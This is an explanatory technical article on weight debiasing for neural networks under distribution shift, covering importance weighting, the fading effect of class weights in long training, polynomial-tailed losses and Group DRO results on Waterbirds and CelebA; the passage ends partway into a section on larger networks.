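# Weight debiasing for neural networks under distribution shift

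## Distribution shift, spurious features and the two kinds of weight

Weight debiasing is a group of methods for making a neural network rely less on features that predict the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. A neural network is a function with many parameters, which training adjusts until the network's outputs match the labels people have given a set of examples. Some debiasing methods give certain training examples more weight than others, while other methods change the parameters directly.

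### Waterbirds

Much of the research relies on a small set of images called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting each one onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still includes the data set among its benchmarks.

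The training set has 4,795 images, which *ExMap* (2024) breaks down as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background would label 4,555 of these images correctly, or 95%, and would do about as well on new photographs with the same mix. But it would mislabel every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, so the same classifier would be right half the time there.

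Real networks fall somewhere between this extreme and a classifier that recognises the bird whatever the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This is the ordinary method of training, which chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples, with every example counting equally. The loss measures how far the network's answer is from the label. To evaluate the network, they divided the images into four groups, each containing the examples that share a label and a value of the misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land. The network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, was only 60.0%.

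The two figures are compatible because the average counts each group in proportion to its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a network can misclassify 40% of them and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is also incomplete, because it measures how many members of a group receive the right label but not how often a given label is right when the model assigns it (the precision). In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 data sets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. In a medical classifier, lower precision could mean more false alarms.

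The background in Waterbirds is a spurious feature, or shortcut, and the bird itself is the core feature. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, define these terms precisely by splitting the input into two parts. A part is core if its distribution, given the label, is the same in training and in testing, and spurious if that distribution changes. A pelican looks the same over either background, but the chance that a waterbird has water behind it drops from 95% in training to 50% in the test set. A feature is therefore spurious only relative to a particular change, and the background remains a good clue as long as the photographs come from the same source. Another standard example is a model that mistakes a cow for a camel because the cow is standing on sand.

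Bias-conflicting examples are training examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Waterbirds has 240 of them, and they are the only training images on which relying on the spurious feature raises the loss.

*SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models on Waterbirds images without training them on the data set, and every model's performance still varied markedly with the spurious cue. But the paper cautions that such models may also make errors because the composite images look unnatural.

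### What can change between training and use

The training data come from a distribution p, and the data the model is used on come from a target distribution q. Distribution shift means that p and q differ. Whether example weights can help depends on how they differ.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not: q(x) differs from p(x), but q(y|x) equals p(y|x). Under label shift, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls target shift, the labels change in frequency but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, label shift would occur if a bird survey moved to a coast where half the birds are waterbirds, up from 23% in the Waterbirds training set, and 95% of the waterbirds still appeared over water. The classifier that relies on the background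 would not lose accuracy under this shift.

The shortcut fails when a change in group proportions weakens the correlation between bird and background. Yang and colleagues describe the training distribution as a mixture of groups with proportions α_g and the target distribution as a mixture of the same groups with different proportions β_g. The distribution of images within each group stays the same.

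These categories overlap. In Waterbirds, the distribution of the label given the whole image does not change, because the image shows which bird it contains. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) therefore treats the shift in Waterbirds as a form of covariate shift between groups. However, the distribution of the label given the background alone does change. In training, 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, and this no longer holds once the backgrounds are balanced.

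Descriptions of the Waterbirds test set also vary. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) calls it balanced across all four combinations of bird and background. Sagawa and colleagues, who created the dataset, say the backgrounds are balanced within each kind of bird, so landbirds can still outnumber waterbirds.

Some shifts bring in inputs never seen in training, which reweighting cannot supply. Changing the proportions of the four Waterbirds groups, for example, cannot produce a gull on a snowfield. Yang and colleagues treated this case separately and found that, on average, none of the balancing schemes they tried beat ERM on data sets with unseen attributes. In their experiments, weighting by class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 69.6% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender. But worst-group accuracy stayed at 76.8% on ImageNetBG,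 which tests object recognition against unfamiliar backgrounds, and fell from 35.0% to 25.0% on NICO++, where some combinations of object and context are missing from training.

### The importance-weighting identity

The case for example weights rests on a short piece of algebra. The aim is to know the average loss under q, and the only plentiful data come from p. Start from the definition of the target average, then multiply and divide by p:

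average loss under q = Σ q(x, y) × loss(x, y)

= Σ p(x, y) × (q(x, y) / p(x, y)) × loss(x, y)

= average under p of (q(x, y) / p(x, y)) × loss(x, y)

The sum runs over all possible examples (for continuous inputs it becomes an integral). The last line is an average over the training distribution, so we can estimate it from training examples. The ratio q/p is the importance weight, so an example twice as common in the target as in training gets a weight of 2. Under covariate shift, the factor p(y|x) appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels, leaving q(x)/p(x).

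Kimura and Hino credit this use of the ratio to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who in 2000 proposed training on the weighted loss to correct for covariate shift. Shimodaira also recognized that, given enough data, a model that can express the true relation between input and label will learn it without weighting. Weighting matters when the model is too simple to express that relation, because it then affects where the model's errors fall.

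The identity holds only if p gives some probability to everything that q does. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that when the target contains examples outside the training distribution, the weighted objective is lower than the true expected loss for every classifier, by exactly the amount those examples contribute. Suppose a tenth of the target photographs show birds on snow and none of the training photographs do. If a classifier gets half of the snow photographs wrong, an error rate estimated from weighted training data is five percentage points too low. No choice of weights can correct this, because the training set has no snow photographs to weight.

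The amount of harm depends on whether the pattern in the covered region extends to the rest. In a toy experiment by the same team, the training data filled two squares of a two-by-two grid and the target data filled all four. Importance weighting still found a good boundary with one arrangement of the labels but failed completely with another.

The ratio must also be known, but usually it has to be estimated from a small sample of target data, which is hard for images. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe a circular dependency. Estimating the ratio well requires a good representation of the images, which comes from a trained classifier, but training that classifier without bias requires the ratio. They alternate between training the classifier and re-estimating the example weights on each small batch.

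Group labels make importance weights much easier to compute. If only the group proportions change, the training probability of an example in group g is α_g times the group's own distribution, and the target probability is β_g times the same distribution. The distribution cancels in the ratio, so the importance weight is β_g/α_g and can be computed without modeling the images.

### What unequal weights cost

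If the target is an equal mix of the four Waterbirds groups, each β_g is one quarter. Since α_g is the group's size n_g divided by the total n, the example weight β_g/α_g is n/(4n_g).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |
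| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 |

One waterbird on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The weighted average estimates the right quantity, but 56 pictures carry a quarter of the weight, so any oddity in them affects the result.

The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted sample. The standard formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights sum to 4,795 and their squares to about 35,240, so the effective sample size is about 652, or 13.6% of the images. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, bound how far the weighted training loss can fall below the true target loss. The bound grows with one over the square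 root of this fraction, so it is 2.7 times as loose for these weights as for equal ones.

The figure of 652 is a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong. One of their objections is that it ignores what is being estimated. Suppose a fixed classifier misclassifies 40% of the waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and makes no other errors. Treating the group sizes as given, the weighted estimate of its error rate is only as precise as 336 direct draws from the target. If the classifier instead misclassified 40% of the landbirds on land, the estimate would be as precise as almost 21,000 draws. Debiasing is meant to fix errors that occur mostly in the small groups, so 652 is probably somewhat high.

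The smallest group, waterbirds on land, accounts for nearly three quarters of the loss in effective sample size. Doubling that group would take 56 new photographs and raise the effective sample size from 652 to 1,026. Doubling the landbirds on land would take 3,498 new photographs and raise it only to 656.

Chatterji and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for label shift. In the worst case, every learning method has an excess error (its error above that of the best possible classifier) of at least a constant times one over the cube root of the number of minority examples. The bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. The theorem covers a simplified setting with a single input variable, but in their experiments with neural networks on an unbalanced set of small images, accuracy likewise rose sharply with more minority examples and hardly at all with more majority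 ones.

A common compromise is to flatten the weights. Kimura and Hino describe a version, also due to Shimodaira, that raises each importance weight to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but improves stability. With a power of one half, the effective sample size for Waterbirds rises to roughly 3,200. The smallest group then carries 6.6% of the total weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM and 25% in the target distribution.

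### Example weights and network weights

The word "weight" has two meanings in this field, and they meet in a single line of the training procedure. At each step, training makes the change

new θ = old θ − η × w × (gradient of the loss on one example)

Here θ stands for the network weights, the learned parameters that remain in the finished model. The step size is η, and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The factor w is the example weight, which multiplies one training example's loss and is used only during training. Sampling can have the same effect on average. Sagawa and colleagues implemented their weights by drawing from each group equally often.

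An example weight thus affects the model only through the gradient, so it has little further effect once the network fits every training example and the losses approach zero. Other methods change the network weights directly. They may refit only the final layer on chosen data, prune parameters, or edit them.

Weight debiasing aims to produce a model that performs well on data unlike those used to build it. A debiasing gain transfers if it persists on a distribution that nobody used to compute the weights or to select the model. A better score on the Waterbirds test set does not by itself show transfer, because Sagawa and colleagues gave the validation set, which researchers use to choose their settings, the same even split of backgrounds as the test set. They point out that a validation set would normally be as skewed as the training data. The better score therefore shows that a method can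 correct for a change its developers had already sampled.

Success on one benchmark is also a weak guide to success on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had reported and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++. Each method was retrained on each data set, so the comparison shows how well a method's success carries over when it is retrained on new data. Checking whether a single trained model keeps its gain in a new setting requires test data from that setting.

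## Class weights that lose their effect: the cats-and-dogs experiment

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether example weights lose their influence in realistic networks as the losses approach zero. They used class weights, which give every image in a class the same weight, and measured how much these changed the network's decisions.

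### Seventeen settings, nine seeds

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Byrd and Lipton used its 5,000 training images of cats and 5,000 of dogs to train a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell the two apart. In one setting, both classes counted equally. In the other 16, they multiplied the loss on one class or the other by 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, so the ratio of the class weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained the network in each setting from nine random starting points, or seeds, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

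The two classes were the same size, so the class weights had no imbalance to correct. Byrd and Lipton tested whether a network would label more images as dogs if mistakes on dogs were weighted 256 times as heavily. They measured the share of "dog" answers on the cat and dog test images, on test images from the other eight classes, and on 1,000 images of random noise.

Early in training, this share depended strongly on the class weights. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the class weights and the networks' answers on any of the three sets of images. The effect of more extreme weights took longer to fade, and much of the fading happened long after the networks had reached perfect accuracy on the training data.

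Two networks can label the same share of images "dog" and still disagree about which images are dogs. Byrd and Lipton therefore took a majority vote over the nine seeds at each of the 17 weight settings and compared the results. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks with the same class weights and different seeds. On the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%. The majority vote removes some of the variation between seeds before agreement is measured, so the two figures in each pair are not quite comparable. Even so, a large effect of the class weights is unlikely.

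The result also held for cars and trucks, and with a different training algorithm. A good classifier may never have to trade mistakes on cats against mistakes on dogs, because the two are distinct, so Byrd and Lipton also made the classes overlap by flipping the labels of 5% of the training images in each. No classifier could then be right about every new example, but the network could still memorise the training set, and the class weights again made little difference. The effect of the weights seems to depend on whether the network can fit its training examples, even when the classes overlap.

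Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text. They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme class weights, the share of "same meaning" answers took over 100 epochs to settle, while people usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs.

Vo (2025) found the same result in a smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, which trained a similar network on the same cat and dog images for 500 epochs, with ratios up to 128:1 and three seeds. The differences between networks trained with different class weights disappeared by about epoch 230.

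### Regularisation and subsampling

L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty that grows with the squared size of the network weights, preserved part of the class weights' effect. With this penalty, the network's answers still depended on the class weights after 1,000 epochs. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not preserve the effect, although people often use it for the same purpose as L2.

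A residual network (a deeper design for images) kept some effect of the class weights when it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and lost that effect without it. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this difference. Batch normalisation limits the effect of growing network weights in every layer except the last, but the last layer's network weights still became large.

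They were not satisfied with L2 regularization as a remedy. The correction should depend on how the target distribution differs from the training distribution, but with L2 its size also depends on the L2 coefficient, which has no obvious connection to that difference.

When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks assigned more images of every kind, including random noise, to the larger class. Class weights that exactly offset the imbalance did not make the predictions balanced again. Vo found the same with imbalances up to 16:1, and L2 regularisation did not help in those experiments either. L2 therefore seems a less reliable fix, though Vo's result comes from one small network and three seeds.

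Byrd and Lipton also tested label shift directly, using all ten classes. They weighted one class differently from the others in training and used the same weights when scoring the test images, so the weighted loss matched the target. The weighting improved test accuracy early in training, but the benefit then wore off. Accuracy took up to 200 epochs to settle in some networks, whereas an earlier study that reported success with class weights stopped after 10.

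### Why the effect fades

The explanation starts from the margin. Write the label as y = +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) be the network's output, with its sign giving the answer. The margin is z = y × f(x). It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the output is further from zero. The logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−z)). At large margins it is almost exactly e^(−z), so an example weight c gives

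c × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log c))

Multiplying the loss by c therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log c. For c = 256, the shift is about 5.5, which changes which examples most affect training when margins are near 5 but is only about 1% of a margin near 500.

Margins grow because the logistic loss never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs raises every margin and lowers the loss on every example, so gradient descent keeps increasing the network weights.

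The consequence shows up with two training points, a dog at x = 1 and a cat at x = −1. Gradient descent fits f(x) = ax + b on the exponential loss, with the dog weighted 256 times as heavily as the cat. Both margins grow without limit, but the gap between them settles at log 256, so b settles at about 2.8 while a keeps growing. The boundary, where f(x) = 0, is at x = −b/a. When a is 5, it is at −0.55, more than halfway from the midpoint to the cat, and when a is 500, it is at −0.006. In the limit it reaches zero, where it would be with equal weights.

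The midpoint here is the max-margin solution, the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training points. With more points, those nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss, because a point whose margin is larger by 10 contributes about 22,000 times less. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that a linear classifier trained this way on separable data (data that some linear boundary classifies perfectly) converges in direction to the max-margin solution.

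Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why example weights cannot alter that limit. Giving a point a weight of 256 is equivalent to including it 256 times. The copies lie in the same place, so the boundary furthest from the nearest points does not move. Deleting points can move it, which is consistent with the subsampling result. L2 regularisation keeps the network weights from growing without limit, so the shift of log c stays large relative to the margins. Dropout does not penalise large network weights.

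### What the later theory proves

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended Soudry's result to weighted losses. For a linear classifier on separable data, any example weights between 1/M and M, for a fixed M, lead to the same max-margin direction. Their bound on the remaining distance to that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

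The example weights appear in the numerator of that bound. The bound is smaller when the weights are concentrated on the points nearest the final boundary, so well-chosen weights can speed up training without changing the boundary it reaches.

The linear theory explains where training is heading, but it probably does not explain how quickly the class weights lost their effect in Byrd and Lipton's deep networks. With 10,000 images in batches of 16, their 1,000 epochs come to 625,000 steps, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 13. If margins grew no faster than this logarithm, a shift of 5.5 would still be substantial relative to them.

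Xu and colleagues proved a related result for nonlinear networks, about solutions with an L2-type penalty. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the smallest margin relative to the size of the network weights approaches its maximum, regardless of the example weights. The proof requires the network's output to scale in a regular way with the network weights, which rules out the bias terms that most networks include. Also, two networks with the same smallest margin could still classify new images differently.

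*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why class weights help early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network told the two large classes apart by step 40 and separated the large classes from the small ones by step 150, but it didn't tell the two small classes apart until step 183. With class weights inversely proportional to class size, it made all these distinctions by about step 70.

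A simplified model that replaces the network's internal features with freely adjustable vectors and uses squared loss reproduces this order. The time it takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number that measures how strongly the distinction shows in the table of training labels. This number is √R times as large for distinctions among large classes as for those among small classes, where R is the ratio of class sizes. Class weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size cancel this difference, so the model learns all the distinctions at about the same rate. The model reaches the same final fit with or without these weights. The digit experiment tracked these distinctions on 220 training images, so it is better evidence for the order of learning than for any gain on new data.

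### A wider class of weighting schemes

Many methods adjust example weights during training, for instance by raising the weights of examples the model gets wrong. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, asked whether this helps. They define generalised reweighting as any procedure that, at each step t, gives each example i a weight q_i(t), with the weights summing to one, and takes a training step on the weighted loss. Importance weighting, ERM and Group DRO all fit this definition. Group DRO raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss and, in practice, needs strong regularisation or early stopping.

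The central argument concerns a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each update adds a combination of the n training inputs to the parameters. The example weights change the proportions in that combination but cannot add a new direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters reachable through these updates fits all n labels. ERM and every reweighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero from the same starting point must therefore end at those parameters.

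The theorem that training reaches zero loss also assumes that the learning rate is small and that each example weight converges to a positive constant. The second assumption excludes subsampling, which sets some example weights to zero.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same linear model.

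They extended the argument to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. With squared loss, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. For classification with logistic loss, they proved convergence to the max-margin solution only for linear models, because the weights of an unregularised network grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down. The theorems therefore do not cover the cats-and-dogs experiment, which used an ordinary convolutional network and a logistic-type loss.

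Zhai and colleagues also proved that a small amount of L2 regularisation does not help. If a wide regularised network with squared loss still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times √ε. In the six-image experiment, the three methods still reached the same solution with a coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10 they reached different solutions, but the training loss stayed above zero. This adds a condition to Byrd and Lipton's finding, which is that the penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

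### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues argued that the fault lies in the shape of the loss. They replaced the exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, roughly 1/z^α for large z. The effect of an example weight c is then

c × z^(−α) = (z / c^(1/α))^(−α)

Under the exponential loss, c subtracts a fixed amount from the margin, but here it divides the margin by a fixed factor, so its proportional effect is the same at a margin of 500 as at a margin of 5.

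In the two-point case with α = 1, gradient descent brings the ratio of the two margins to the cube root of 256, about 6.3. The boundary settles at −0.73 and stays there as training continues. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises the sum of w_i/z_i^α over the training examples, where w_i is the example weight. That direction gives larger margins to examples with larger w_i.

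The cube root suggests that ordinary importance weights will often be too small. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) gives a matching formula for linear models with very many input dimensions. Weighting an example by Q has the effect of multiplying its label by Q^(1/(m+2)), where m is the power in the tail. With m = 1 this is again a cube root, and a heavier tail (a smaller m) gives a stronger effect.

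Wang and colleagues prove their guarantee for cubed importance weights. They assume that the two classes form clusters in a space with far more dimensions than training examples, and that the test classes are balanced. If the larger class outnumbers the smaller by τ to 1, weighting each example in the smaller class by about τ³ brings the test error to zero as the problem grows in a suitable way. The max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

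They tested the idea by training neural networks on two image sets. One had ten cats for every dog. The other was a 2% sample of the CelebA faces, in which the smallest of four groups, defined by hair colour and gender, had 33 images. Both test sets were balanced. The table gives average test accuracy over ten seeds. "Raised" means importance weights raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.

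| Training | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fit, equal example weights | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Full fit, importance weights | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Full fit, raised importance weights | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Early stopping, importance weights | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
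| Early stopping, raised importance weights | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

Cross-entropy is the general form of the logistic loss. When the networks fitted all their training data, importance weights did not help under cross-entropy, while weights raised to a power added 6.6 and 4.2 points under the polynomial loss. Part of that gain only makes up for the polynomial loss performing worse than cross-entropy when no weights are used.

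On CelebA, ordinary importance weights with cross-entropy and early stopping reached 84.9%, above the 82.7% of the polynomial loss at full fit. On cats and dogs, the two approaches came within half a point of each other. On this evidence, the polynomial loss adds little for someone who is free to stop early.

Further tuning raised the polynomial loss's score on cats and dogs to 67.3%. Logit adjustment, a rival method that adds a constant to the output for each class, reached 66.9%. Wang and colleagues compare such constants to example weights under an exponential tail, and in theory their effect should also fade. Logit adjustment's good score suggests that a network can fit all its training data and still be far from the theoretical limit.

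On CelebA, the tuned polynomial loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1%, but this result varied widely between runs, with only 33 images per group. The test sets all had the balance that the importance weights were meant to produce, so these scores are not evidence of transfer.

In *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) repeated the six-digit experiment with both kinds of loss. Under the logistic loss, training stopped when the loss became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. By then, the distance between the weighted and unweighted solutions, each scaled to length one, had fallen to about 0.06. Under the polynomial loss, the distance was above 0.22 and still growing.

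### Training that stops short of the limit

The negative result applies to networks that fit all their training data and then continue training for a long time, but much of modern practice differs. Fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a new task, often lasts only a few epochs. After three or four epochs, class weights still affect BERT's answers. Fine-tuning also changes the starting point. In Zhai and colleagues' linear theory, the final solution depends on both the starting point and the training examples, so a better starting point can improve the result with or without example weights.

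Weight decay (L2 regularisation) is another exception if it is strong enough to keep the network from fitting its data closely. The coefficients people choose for other reasons may be too small for this.

The clearest exception is data that the model cannot fit, because example weights still affect where its errors fall. Xu and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier on such data, the weights affect the solution however long training lasts. In Vo's experiments with two interlocking crescents of points, a linear classifier could not separate the crescents, and after 10,000 epochs its boundary still favoured the class with the larger weight. A small neural network separated them perfectly and ended with much the same boundary whatever the class weights. When only a network's last layer is retrained, it often cannot separate the data either. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis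 and Sankar, 2025) shows that example weights still work in this case if they take account of the number of parameters per example.

In all these cases, example weights can change the model but may not improve it. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on realistic data in which methods for distribution shift did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping. Using early stopping or weight decay also requires choosing when to stop or how strong to make the penalty. Wang and colleagues chose their stopping points by validation accuracy, weighted to match the balance of the test set, which requires knowing that balance in advance.

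## Weighting known groups: Group DRO and simple balancing on Waterbirds

Importance weights correct for one target distribution, such as an equal mix of the four Waterbirds groups, but the mix a model will be used on is often unknown. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds in 2019, accounts for every possible mix by minimising the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs a group label for every training example, but the trained network doesn't need group labels to make predictions.

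### Minimising the largest group loss

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g of a network with network weights θ. Group DRO looks for

the θ that minimises max over g of L_g(θ)

This is the same as

the θ that minimises max over q of Σ q_g × L_g(θ)

where the group weights q_g are at least zero and sum to one. The two are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on its largest term. In the second form, each choice of q is a possible mix of groups in the target distribution, and the network has to do well on the worst of them.

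The second form also leads to an algorithm that alternates between two updates. The first multiplies each group weight by an exponential of the group's loss and rescales the results to sum to one:

new q_g = q_g × exp(η_q × L_g) / (the sum of q_h × exp(η_q × L_h) over all groups h)

The second is an ordinary gradient step on the network weights, using the new group weights:

new θ = old θ − η × Σ q_g × (gradient of L_g)

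In practice, both updates use the losses on a small batch of examples. The table shows the first update with made-up losses, equal starting weights and a step size η_q of 0.1. The last column gives the group weights after 50 such updates if the losses stayed the same.

| Group | Loss | Old group weight | Multiplier | New group weight | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 25% | 1.010 | 23.6% | 0.1% |
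| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 25% | 1.083 | 25.3% | 2.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 25% | 1.162 | 27.1% | 96.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 25% | 1.030 | 24.0% | 0.2% |

A single update changes the weights only slightly, but the multipliers compound. In real training, as waterbirds on land gain weight, the network fits them better and their loss falls, until another group has the highest loss and starts to gain weight instead.

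Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. Their version shifts the weights gradually, and they proved that its worst-group loss approaches the minimum at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. The proof requires a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks do not have.

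When the loss is convex, the Group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two data points in which Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights lead to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

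### Results with and without a close fit

Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature, since 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are. The smallest group is the 1,387 blond men. Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA has no small group in its larger class, people without blond hair, which contains 71,629 women and 66,874 men.

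The experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained in three ways. Standard training ran for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, with the usual L2 coefficient of 0.0001. A second set of runs raised the coefficient to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and a third stopped after one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
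|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under standard training, every network correctly classified at least 99.9% of its worst training group. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, so it has almost nothing left to minimise once the losses on all groups are near zero. The remaining errors occur because the networks don't generalise to new members of the small groups.

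Strong L2 regularization kept the networks from fitting every training example. Networks trained with ERM lost accuracy on the small groups, and their worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images fell to 35.7%. With group DRO, it stayed at 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test images.

Comparing the two methods under the same regularisation exaggerates the benefit of Group DRO, because regularisation made ERM worse. At its best, Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy over standard ERM by 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. The whole gain on CelebA depended on not fitting the training data fully. On Waterbirds, Group DRO gained 17 of the 26 points under standard training, although Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly in that setting. Group DRO with one epoch of training also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds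 and from 94.8% to 91.8% on CelebA.

Even with strong L2 regularization, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by about three points. On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

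Much of Group DRO's advantage over ERM comes from balancing the groups. Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with sampling every group equally often, tuning each method's regularisation and stopping point. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9% respectively.

Adaptive weights mattered more on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model can use negation words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction". Equal sampling scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

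Group DRO also outperformed ERM on CelebA when the groups were imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when Group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Larger networks and the cost of memorising

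A larger network can fit its training data more easily, so it should benefit less from group weights. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by giving each example a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group.

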